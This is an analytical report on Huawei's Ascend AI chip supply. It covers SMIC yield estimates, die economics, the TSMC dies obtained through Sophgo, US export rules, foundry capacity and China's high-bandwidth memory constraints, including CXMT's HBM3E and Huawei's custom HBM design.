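The published yield figures for N+3 are forecasts and targets. A Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki forecast a yield of about 30% for SMIC's "5-nanometre" process before full-scale production began. According to an unattributed analysis in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a forum discussion, N+3 must yield at least 50% for mass production of the 950. Ahmad and Wagner's teardown can't establish the yield, because a working chip doesn't show how many others SMIC discarded. They do conclude that N+3 is less mature than TSMC's N6. After the third quarter of 2025, TrendForce still ranked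 N+2 as China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process.

| Date | Origin | Yield | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Reuters | About 20% | 910C |
| February 2025 | Financial Times | Nearly 40% | 910C |
| March 2025 | CSIS | About 20% | SMIC's advanced chips |
| March 2025 | CSIS | About 75% | 910C, packaging only |
| May 2025 | Mizuho | About 30% | SMIC in general |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | 910B |
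| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Below TSMC's | Assumption for Ascend dies and packages |
| Late 2025 | Bloomberg | About 20% | Cambricon's largest dies |
| Before production | Korean press | About 30% | Forecast for SMIC's "5-nanometre" process |

### Why they conflict

Some of the disagreement may arise because some estimates count working dies and others count working packages. If 40% of dies work and 75% of packages survive assembly, only 30% of the dies on a wafer end up in a chip that Huawei can sell. The Financial Times and Morgan Stanley could then both be right, although there is no evidence that one measured die yield and the other measured yield after packaging.

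A stranger pair of numbers appears in Tsai and Li's article, which gives late-2024 yields of 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B. Both chips use the same die, so the die yield should be the same. The arithmetic works if Huawei assembled the 910C's two dies without testing them first and 80% of packages survived:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20

But chipmakers normally test dies before assembly, because a defective die wastes the working die and memory packaged with it. It seems more likely that Huawei required better dies for the 910C, or that the two figures came from sources that used different definitions.

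The yield of an AI chip depends heavily on whether partly faulty dies count as working. An accelerator die repeats the same core many times, so the maker can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slightly weaker product. Design & Reuse, a trade site that relays the Reuters report, defines yield as the share of chips that come out "fully functional", which would exclude such dies. At 0.26 defects per cm², about 18% of the 910C's dies have no flaws and another 31% have exactly one. If the cores cover half of the die and Huawei can sell any die whose only flaw is in a core, counting those dies raises the yield from 18% to 33% without any change in the factory.

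It isn't clear how often Huawei switches cores off. Die shots described by Tom's Hardware show that the 910B made by SMIC has fewer cores than the original 910 made by TSMC, which has 32. That is a difference in design, and die shots can't show which cores are switched on.

Yield also depends on die size. At 0.2 defects per cm², the same production line would yield 76% on a 137 mm² phone die and 20% on an 800 mm² accelerator. An average for SMIC's advanced chips, such as Mizuho's, could therefore be well above Ascend's yield. Ascend's yield could also be higher than the 20% Bloomberg reported for Cambricon's largest dies, if those dies are larger than Ascend's. Many of the 910Cs Huawei assembled contained TSMC dies, so a yield calculated from finished packages may partly reflect TSMC's yield.

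Most estimates of the yield for the large Ascend die on N+2 in 2025 fall between 20% and 40%, or 16 to 32 working dies per wafer. Yield alone therefore makes any forecast of output from the number of wafers uncertain by a factor of two.

### Why the 950 has smaller dies

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably gave the 950 smaller compute dies than the 910C to improve yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, which has more trouble making large dies with good yield.

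Because the 950's die is smaller, about 1.8 times as many fit on a wafer, and a larger share of them work. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer yields 3.6 times as many good dies as it did with the larger die, which more than makes up for the 950's lower rating per chip. With the 950 rated at 0.51 of an H100 and the 910C at 0.79, a wafer of 950s adds up to about 13 H100-equivalents and a wafer of 910Cs to fewer than 6. At 0.14 defects per cm², the relative advantage narrows to 21 H100-equivalents against 13.

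These calculations assume that N+3 has the same defect density as N+2, but N+3 could be much worse and the 950 would still yield more good dies per wafer than the 910C. If 40% of the 910C's dies work on N+2, a wafer provides 32 good dies. The 950 would drop to that number only if its die yield fell to about 22%.

The same problem will return with the 960. To double the 950's computing power on the same process, Huawei could double the size of the two dies or use four of the present size. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer would give about 8 good 800 mm² dies, enough for 4 packages, or enough good 400 mm² dies for 12 packages of four. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also expects smaller dies and advanced packaging to let Chinese designers achieve reasonable yields and large volumes.

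But splitting a chip into several dies has drawbacks. The dies have to exchange data across the package, and each additional die is another part that can fail in assembly. When a package fails, several good dies and its memory are lost too. More advanced Chinese memory is scarce partly because of low yields. Only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E chips from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix in South Korea, according to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*.

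### The cost of a working die

The good dies have to pay for the bad ones:

cost per good die = wafer cost / (gross dies × yield)

SMIC's wafer prices are uncertain, so these estimates assume a round $10,000 per wafer. At that price, a working 910C die costs about $700 at an 18% yield and $310 at 40%. A working 950 die costs about $200 at 35% and $120 at 58%. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei spent roughly $500 million on the wafers it obtained from TSMC through a shell company. Dividing that by SemiAnalysis's count of 2.9 million TSMC dies gives about $170 per die.

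Even the worst of these figures is small compared with the value of an accelerator. At an 18% die yield, the logic silicon in a finished 910C costs about $1,900, assuming two dies per package and the loss of a quarter of the packages in assembly. Zafar reports that Morgan Stanley valued a 910C at RMB 110,000, or about $15,000. Even if wafers cost twice as much as assumed, the logic would account for only a quarter of that. If higher yields did make the Ascend line profitable, it was probably mainly because Huawei had more chips to sell and could spread its fixed costs over them.

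The greater loss is the other chips SMIC could have made. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer gives about 320 good Kirin phone dies or enough dies for seven 910Cs, so each 910C uses as much wafer as about 45 phone chips. Patel and colleagues say that phone processors make better business sense at such yields, and that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small part of its capacity for this reason. Competition for the wafers has also increased. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than design skill.

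Design & Reuse says an advanced chip needs a yield of more than 70% to be commercially viable. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) puts the industry standard for chips like the 910C at 60%. Such thresholds make sense in an open market, where a competitor with a 70% yield on a 665 mm² die would get 56 good dies per wafer, while SMIC, at 18%, gets 14. If the wafers cost the same, each of the competitor's good dies would cost a quarter as much. Export controls keep much of that competition out of China, so Huawei can sell a chip with an expensive die as long as its customers can't easily buy a better one.

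The Chinese state may also value the chips more highly than the market does. Patel and colleagues think ASML's older scanners could probably make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre class if the economics can be "ignored or subsidized". SMIC hasn't always made decisions on purely commercial grounds. According to the policy journal American Affairs, SMIC came under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its DUV machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields.

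Subsidies can cover the cost of failed dies, but SMIC still loses the scanner time it used to make them. At a die yield of 18%, SMIC has to process more than twice as many wafers as at 40% to deliver the same number of 910Cs.

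## The supply of logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei designed the 910B and 910C for SMIC's N+2 process, but most of the chips it shipped in 2024 and 2025 probably contain TSMC dies. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* attributed "the vast majority" of both chips to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. SMIC's exact share is unknown and, based on the available estimates, could be close to zero.

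### The Sophgo orders

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. In a letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a front company that ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. The committee took the dollar figure from SemiAnalysis.

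Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei, according to Claims Journal (2025). Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. Most analysts assume SMIC gets 16 to 32 good dies per wafer, so it would have needed 90,000 to 180,000 wafers to make that many. That would take two to four months on all the advanced lines that Patel and colleagues think SMIC had at the end of 2025.

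The orders came to light in October 2024, after TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a die made by TSMC, as Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. It also told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity", according to its annual report, quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company* (2025).

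Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei, according to Reuters' *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions took effect (The Korea Times, 2024). Neither Sophgo nor Huawei explained how the die got into the 910B.

The US Commerce Department responded on 15 January 2025 with two rules, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025). One requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip, unless an exception applies. The other placed more companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. The department added Sophgo to the list that month, according to Verdict.

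TSMC may also have to pay a penalty of more than $1 billion. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* states that TSMC had been fined by October 2025, but the House committee's August 2026 letter still calls the penalty "potential".

The foundry rule let Chinese designers keep using TSMC without a licence if a foundry or an approved packaging company certified that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended this exemption for companies headquartered in China, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (经济观察报 [Economic Observer], 2026). They now need either a licence or an advance official US ruling that the chip is not controlled.

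Stricter paperwork may not stop a buyer who lies about who the customer is. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms still use shell companies to get past foundries' checks. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switch chips and data-centre processors from TSMC this way.

### The 910C teardown

TechInsights (2025) confirmed in August 2025 that it had also received the 910C and released its first analyses to subscribers. In October it announced that it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, with stacks from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another.

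The press reports don't explain which features identified the manufacturers. The best public corroboration comes from TSMC, which didn't dispute the finding despite having strong reason to. According to *Huawei used components from large Asian tech names in leading AI chips* (2025), TSMC said that the 910C appeared to contain the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business with blacklisted companies.

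The 910C has two compute dies, and TSMC made both in the samples that TechInsights opened. The teardown disproved the account in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which argued that the 910C had a single compute die, that SMIC made the 910B and 910C, and that TSMC had made only the die of the original 910.

A few samples can't establish what proportion of 910Cs have TSMC dies, though. If SMIC had made the dies in 40% of all 910Cs, three chips picked at random would still all have TSMC dies 22% of the time (0.6³), and five would 8% of the time. SemiAnalysis strengthens the case somewhat by saying that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies, but it doesn't say how many there were. The chips also weren't selected at random. Several bought together may come from one production batch, and those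 that reach a foreign laboratory may be older than average.

### How long the stockpile could last

Shipment estimates are a better guide than the samples. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. A 910C takes two dies and a 910B takes one, so the 2025 shipments needed:

2 × 653,000 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies

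Adding at least 507,000 for 2024 gives about 2 million over the two years, or 2.6 million if a quarter of the packages failed in assembly. Both totals are below 2.9 million, so Huawei could have built almost every Ascend it shipped in those years without SMIC dies.

That doesn't mean it did. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many would go unused until Huawei could get memory for them. This figure is doubtful, because they wrote in the same report that China could have made only 1.175 million Ascends that year from both foundries' dies, even with unlimited memory. But if SMIC was making close to that many, Huawei must have been storing many dies from one foundry or the other.

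Forecasts of when the TSMC dies would run out differ by about half a year. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected them to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. The Bloomberg article on the teardown, reposted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, cites SemiAnalysis for the claim that Huawei had enough dies for the 910C through the end of 2025. Notebookcheck expected the dies to last until summer 2026.

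The June date also implies that SMIC supplied only a small share of the dies. If Huawei had continued at its 2025 pace until June 2026, it would have used 2.7 million dies in total, or 3.6 million allowing for assembly losses. For 2.9 million TSMC dies to be gone by then, they would have had to make up at least 80% of all the dies used.

Reporting from 2026 does not confirm that the stockpile ran out. In December 2025, Moolenaar (2025) of the House Select Committee on China said that China would now have to rely on domestic production of the 910C, and doubted that it could produce the chip at scale. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers could no longer get the chip. The stockpiled dies may have run out, but a lack of memory or strong demand would also explain the shortage.

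Early 910C volumes are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can deliver. They are also weak evidence for or against the need for EUV, since TSMC's original 7-nanometre process used DUV machines too. SMIC's disadvantages were less experience than TSMC and restricted access to equipment, spare parts and service. Benchmarks of the 910C may also be misleading, because the chips tested may have had TSMC dies, and SMIC's version could be slower or use more power. The Ascend 950 will be a much better test of SMIC, because it can't use the old TSMC dies.

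### SMIC's capacity and its customers

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre and finer lines at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the estimate conservative. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025) cites a Financial Times report of a faster expansion, in which SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026.

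SMIC's accounts don't show how much advanced capacity it has, because they combine its advanced production lines with older ones that have much more capacity. In September 2026, it reported a total capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month, measured in 200 mm equivalents. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this equals about 496,000 300 mm wafers a month. An advanced capacity of 60,000 would be 12% of that total.

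The share that goes to Ascend is even harder to establish. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column on the Chinese site TMTPost, says Huawei gets 15,000 N+2 wafers a month under a five-year contract, or 43% of the supply, and Cambricon gets 3,000 to 4,000, or 9% to 11%. Huawei's and Cambricon's shares both imply a total of about 35,000 wafers a month. But the column also says SMIC is aiming for 70,000 a month by the end of 2026, and 15,000 is only 21% of that. It may have mixed current capacity with a target, and its wafer counts are rough at best.

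Huawei's phones also use wafers that could go to Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could shift capacity from phones to AI with little harm to China, because Xiaomi and Oppo could have TSMC make their phone processors.

The rule of November 2026 weakens that argument. High-end phone processors mostly have fewer than 30 billion transistors, so their Chinese designers had relied on the certification route that the rule closed. Some designers are now considering making backup versions at Chinese foundries. Moving a chip will take months because each foundry has its own design rules and the chip will need a new layout, new masks and trial production. Chips that already have an American ruling in their favour can stay at TSMC.

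SMIC has little room for new orders. It used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), and 97.3% in the third quarter, according to Economic Observer. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company had slowed engineering and research wafers to make room for urgent orders. This may later hold back yield improvements and new processes, because foundries use such wafers to develop both.

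Lin Meibing, an analyst quoted in the same article, said Chinese foundries had already allocated almost all their advanced capacity for the first half of 2027, and significant new capacity would arrive only in the second half. Zhao said sought-after equipment took 16 to 24 months to deliver, and the scarcest tools took longer. A supply-chain source told the newspaper that Ascend would still account for the largest share of Chinese AI chips delivered in 2027, followed by those of Alibaba's design unit, T-Head.

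### Is SMIC the bottleneck?

Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that SMIC would "no longer be the bottleneck" for Ascend by the end of that year. Their baseline forecast requires at most 20,000 wafers a month. Ten months later, Liang and Li described 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity. Both accounts can be true, because the forecast is only about Huawei, while Liang and Li describe the whole Chinese industry.

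Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 gives a way to test them. That is 125,000 finished packages a month. If a quarter of the packages fail in assembly, the number of wafers needed depends mostly on the chip and the defect density:

| Chip and defects per cm² | Working packages per wafer | Wafers per month | Share of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, 0.26 | 5 | 25,000 | 42% |
| 910C, 0.14 | 12 | 10,400 | 17% |
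| 950, 0.26 | 19 | 6,600 | 11% |
| 950, 0.14 | 31 | 4,000 | 7% |

The real mix includes both chips, so the requirement lies between the extremes. Huawei's reported 15,000 wafers a month would be enough in every case except the first. The 950 rows are uncertain because they assume that N+3 is no worse than N+2, and because the capacity estimate doesn't show how many of the 60,000 wafers can run on N+3.

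Patel and colleagues are probably right that memory constrains Huawei more than logic dies do, as long as the memory shortage keeps Ascend output near its present level. Lin also ranks HBM ahead of advanced logic as the tightest constraint on Chinese AI chips. But if memory became plentiful, SMIC could quickly become the bottleneck again. Patel and colleagues thought that with unlimited memory, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. By the same calculation, this would take 35,000 wafers a month at the lower defect density and 83,000 at the higher one, which is more than SMIC's advanced capacity.

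Other chip designers already face a shortage of SMIC's capacity. The TMTPost column puts Chinese demand for AI chips in 2026 at 4.2 million and SMIC's supply at 2.6 million. Its numbers are weak, but the order of magnitude is plausible. Making 4.2 million chips as demanding as the 910C would take 29,000 to 70,000 wafers a month, on lines that also have to make phone processors. Because Huawei has priority at SMIC, much of this shortage falls on its rivals instead of Ascend, so making more Ascends doesn't necessarily increase China's total computing power by the same amount.

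### Factories outside SMIC

Huawei is also trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and that two more would follow in 2026, according to TrendForce. At full output, the three could exceed the capacity of SMIC's comparable lines at the time.

If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, Huawei has been buying chipmaking tools on the necessary scale. Patel and colleagues put its spending at $7.3 billion in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They think Huawei owns and operates several new factories, some of which are not subject to the strictest export controls. This matters because the rules on ASML's older immersion scanners depend partly on which factory receives them.

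However, a new line needs months of testing and yield improvement after its equipment is installed, even if it copies a process that SMIC already runs. Competition for advanced wafers in late 2026 would probably be less severe if the three factories had reached full output on schedule. Lin's expectation that new capacity will arrive in the second half of 2027 also suggests that the factories are still short of full output.

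Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is starting on a smaller scale than SMIC. Reuters reported that it could make 7-nanometre-class chips and would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei reportedly helped develop the line, and the AI chip designer Biren plans to use it. At 3,000 wafers a month and SMIC's estimated yields, it could supply roughly 180,000 to 430,000 910C-sized packages a year. That would be a large addition for Biren, but a new line will probably start with lower yields than SMIC's. Hua Hong may help Ascend indirectly, if it takes customers who would otherwise compete with Huawei for wafers at SMIC.

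## High-bandwidth memory as the limit on output

In 2025 and 2026 Huawei could get more logic dies than it could supply with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's trade negotiators seem to have seen memory as the constraint too. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked the United States in 2025 to relax its controls on HBM, but not for access to TSMC or for lithography tools. Three foreign companies make almost all of the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

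### Why language models need fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For every token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, or at least those that the model uses for that token. That sets a ceiling on speed for a single user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

An Ascend 950PR, which has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, could generate at most 23 tokens a second with a model that reads 70 billion one-byte parameters for each token. The limit would be 48 for an H100 and 57 for a 950DT, although the 950DT does arithmetic no faster than the 950PR.

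Serving many users at once is more efficient because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At its rated 1,000 trillion operations a second, the 950PR can do 625 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, so it would need about 310 simultaneous users before arithmetic became the limit. The 950DT would need 125. Real workloads demand more of the memory, because the chip also has to read each user's key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. Users can't share these caches, so with long conversations memory can remain the bottleneck at any number of users.

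Prefill depends much less on memory bandwidth. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

### Building a stack

HBM gets its bandwidth from thousands of short connections, which conventional memory on a circuit board has no room for. The manufacturer starts with finished wafers of DRAM and then has to:

1. Etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper. These are the through-silicon vias, which carry signals and power between layers.
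2. Glue each wafer to a rigid carrier and grind it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hair.
3. Cut the wafer into dies without cracking them.
4. Stack eight or more dies on a base die and bond them together, usually through tiny solder bumps.
5. Test the finished stack before it goes into a package with the logic dies.

One bad layer can ruin a stack, so small losses add up quickly. If each layer and its bond survive with probability p, the yield of a stack with n layers is:

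Y = pⁿ

A 70% yield on an eight-layer stack requires about 96% of layers to survive, and a 25% yield requires 84%. A factory that gets a 40% yield on eight layers would get 25% on twelve at the same survival rate per layer. This calculation leaves out repairs and spare circuits, but it explains why a company that makes good ordinary DRAM can still be bad at making HBM.

China's access to equipment for making HBM varies by step. Epoch AI compiled its list of chip-stacking tools for stacked logic, but HBM shares the early steps. American controls cover the tools that line and fill the vias, as well as via-etching tools from Lam Research but not those from Tokyo Electron. Grinding tools face few restrictions, and tools for cutting wafers and attaching them to carriers face none. Patel and colleagues saw the vias as less of an obstacle in 2025, writing that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could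 still buy leading via equipment from Japanese suppliers. They also thought restrictions on the best bonding machines mattered little, because older machines do the same job more slowly but at not much greater cost.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to add it to its trade blacklist. The United States had not done so as of September 2025. The Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity for vias and stacking, which the Korean and American memory makers do themselves. Sanctions on CXMT alone would therefore leave other Chinese companies free to do some of the hardest steps.

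### The stockpile of foreign stacks

Until 2026 Huawei mostly avoided the difficulty by using Korean memory, as the 910C teardown confirmed. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks. Each holds 16 GB, and a 910C needs eight of them for its 128 GB:

13 million / 8 ≈ 1.6 million packages

That figure is an upper limit, because some packages fail in assembly and the memory in them is lost. At the 80% packaging yield Epoch AI assumes, the same stacks would make 1.3 million working 910Cs. Huawei also didn't get all of the stacks, and it used some in 910Bs, which take four each.

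Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly. It had failed to become a supplier for Western accelerators, so it had memory to sell, and Chinese customers passed it on to Huawei. Seven million of those stacks went to China in the four weeks between December 2024, when the American controls were announced, and the compliance deadline. Buyers had started preparing earlier, because officials and the press had signalled the rule for months.

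Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis disagree about how long the stockpile lasted. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, reached Huawei. It then subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 and 2025:

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 working 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which saved part of the stockpile. It expects Huawei to use up the rest of the stockpile during 2026.

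Patel and colleagues expected the shortage to start by the end of 2025. At the same packaging yield, their shipment estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used 9.8 million stacks, which would have left it only about 600,000. Their disagreement with Epoch AI depends mostly on how many of the 2024 chips used memory from the stockpile. If Huawei built many of them with stacks it had bought earlier, Epoch AI's later date is more plausible. Either way, Huawei entered 2026 with much less foreign memory than it had used in 2025.

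### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT is starting with HBM3E, the fifth generation of HBM and the one before the latest, HBM4. It began developing HBM3E in 2024. In late October 2026, two people familiar with its plans told Reuters that its yield was 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said that limited production would begin within two months. CXMT had sent several Chinese chip designers samples of two versions, a standard design and one modified to improve the yield.

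The memory also performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E in tests, and one of the sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT went ahead anyway, which is good evidence that Chinese chip designers badly need memory.

In newer estimates from early December, Morgan Stanley put CXMT's HBM3E yield at about 40% and said that mass production had begun in November, while Nomura put the yield after final testing at about 25%, according to the Korean news report by 장 (2026), *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. Both could be right if Morgan Stanley counted stacks before the final test and about 63% of them pass it. But Nomura's figure is also in the middle of the range that Reuters reported five weeks earlier, so Morgan Stanley may be too optimistic. A 40% yield would produce 60% more memory than a 25% yield from the same number of wafers.

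"Mass production" probably overstates China's HBM production so far. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes CXMT's HBM3E production as risk production, in which a factory runs wafers before it has finished proving the process, and puts mass production in 2027. CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

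CXMT's yield may improve quickly. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives an expected range of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. It also gives reported yields of 10% to 20% for Samsung and SK Hynix when they started making HBM3E in 2024. Neither company publishes its yields, so the comparison is no more reliable than the estimates for CXMT. It is also a poor guide to how fast CXMT will catch up, because both Korean companies had already made several generations of HBM.

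Even with those gains, Morgan Stanley expects enough domestic HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 chips, which would leave more than 80% of the AI chips that China ships that year without it (林, 2026, *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*). Huawei will have to share the supply. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Huawei's rival Cambricon were already testing CXMT's memory in September.

### Wafers for HBM

CXMT makes plenty of DRAM. It had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier. What it lacks is the equipment to turn more of those wafers into HBM. SemiAnalysis has estimated how many it will set aside, and Epoch AI uses the figures in its model of Huawei's output:

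| End of year | CXMT wafers per month for HBM | Share of CXMT's DRAM capacity | Huawei's assumed share of the HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | Not given | Not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

The 2026 row implies that CXMT's total DRAM capacity is about 350,000 wafers a month. Nomura gives the same total for the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier, and expects about 600,000 in 2030. This supports the estimate of CXMT's total capacity but not the estimate of how much of it will go to HBM, which is the number that matters for Ascend.

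Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its DRAM wafers. But Morgan Stanley expects the world's DRAM supply to fall about 17% short of demand in 2026 and 15% short in 2027, so CXMT can easily sell ordinary memory, on which it has better yields. Without political pressure or very high HBM prices, it would have little reason to convert its lines to HBM quickly.

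XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, is also starting to make HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. This adds only modestly to Huawei's estimated supply, so an error in the assumption would not change the estimate much.

### The memory in the 950PR and 950DT

Huawei responded to the shortage by splitting the 950 into two chips, only one of which has memory clearly fast enough to count as HBM. Huawei says it designed the memory for both. The 950PR has 128 GB of HiBL 1.0, which Huawei describes as a low-cost form of HBM. The 950DT has 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0, which delivers 4 terabytes a second.

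Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's HiBL memory is really HBM. It thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which CXMT was already making in large quantities. When the 950PR went into mass production in the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's HBM output was far too small to supply hundreds of thousands of chips. In a picture that supposedly shows the 950PR, the memory is also too far from the compute dies for HBM, with what look like input and output dies in between. The bandwidth is also consistent with memory other than HBM. At 1.6 terabytes a second, it is half the 910C's, and Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 matches it with graphics memory.

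This evidence is inconclusive because nobody has confirmed that the picture is genuine. Epoch AI itself says CXMT may have made a custom, non-standard memory for Huawei. Downing notes that Huawei ships its memory without naming the supplier. For a buyer, the supplier matters less than the bandwidth, which makes the 950PR reasonable for prefill and poor for decode.

Huawei's documentation for the 950DT gives a better clue to who supplies its memory. It lists a second version, also with four stacks, that has 96 GB of memory and the same bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. A 950DT with one faulty stack would have 108 GB and 3 terabytes a second, so Epoch AI concludes that the 96 GB version uses shorter stacks, with eight layers of DRAM each rather than twelve. Eight layers are easier for a new manufacturer to make, so this version looks designed for CXMT's memory. The old Samsung stacks would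 not fit, because they hold 16 GB each and this version needs 24 GB per stack.

To reach its advertised 4 terabytes a second with four stacks, the 950DT needs 1 terabyte a second from each. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8, for a total of about 3.3. If CXMT's product performs more like HBM3, as its reported test results suggest, a 950DT that uses it may fall short of the advertised bandwidth.

### The 4,096-bit design

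Huawei is working on a more ambitious memory of its own. The draft programme of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference lists a Huawei paper, due to be presented in San Francisco on 16 February 2027, on a custom HBM with 64 channels and 4,096 data connections. Standard HBM4 has half as many connections, according to 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*. Huawei's memory also includes its own controllers, which normally sit on the logic die.

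Bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each:

4,096 × 2 gigabits per second / 8 = 1,024 gigabytes per second

A stack this wide could supply a quarter of the 950DT's bandwidth with connections that each run at only 2 gigabits a second. At the same conference, Samsung plans to present an HBM4E with connections that run at 17. A wide interface would suit Huawei because it can't buy the fastest DRAM, but the company has not yet published the speed of its connections.

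The drawback is that the stacks are hard to manufacture. Huawei joins five layers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper pads directly, without solder. This allows far more connections in the same area, but the surfaces have to be extremely flat and the alignment extremely precise. SK Hynix doesn't expect the industry to adopt hybrid bonding widely until HBM4E or HBM5. Huawei also bonds whole wafers, so it can't pick out the good dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of five-layer stacks would have no bad die, even with perfect bonding.

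China has some advantages in this approach. Its flash-memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its products, and Epoch AI lists wafer-to-wafer bonding machines as free of export controls. The conference also accepts only papers with measurements from real silicon (李, 2026, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*), so Huawei must have built at least some working samples.

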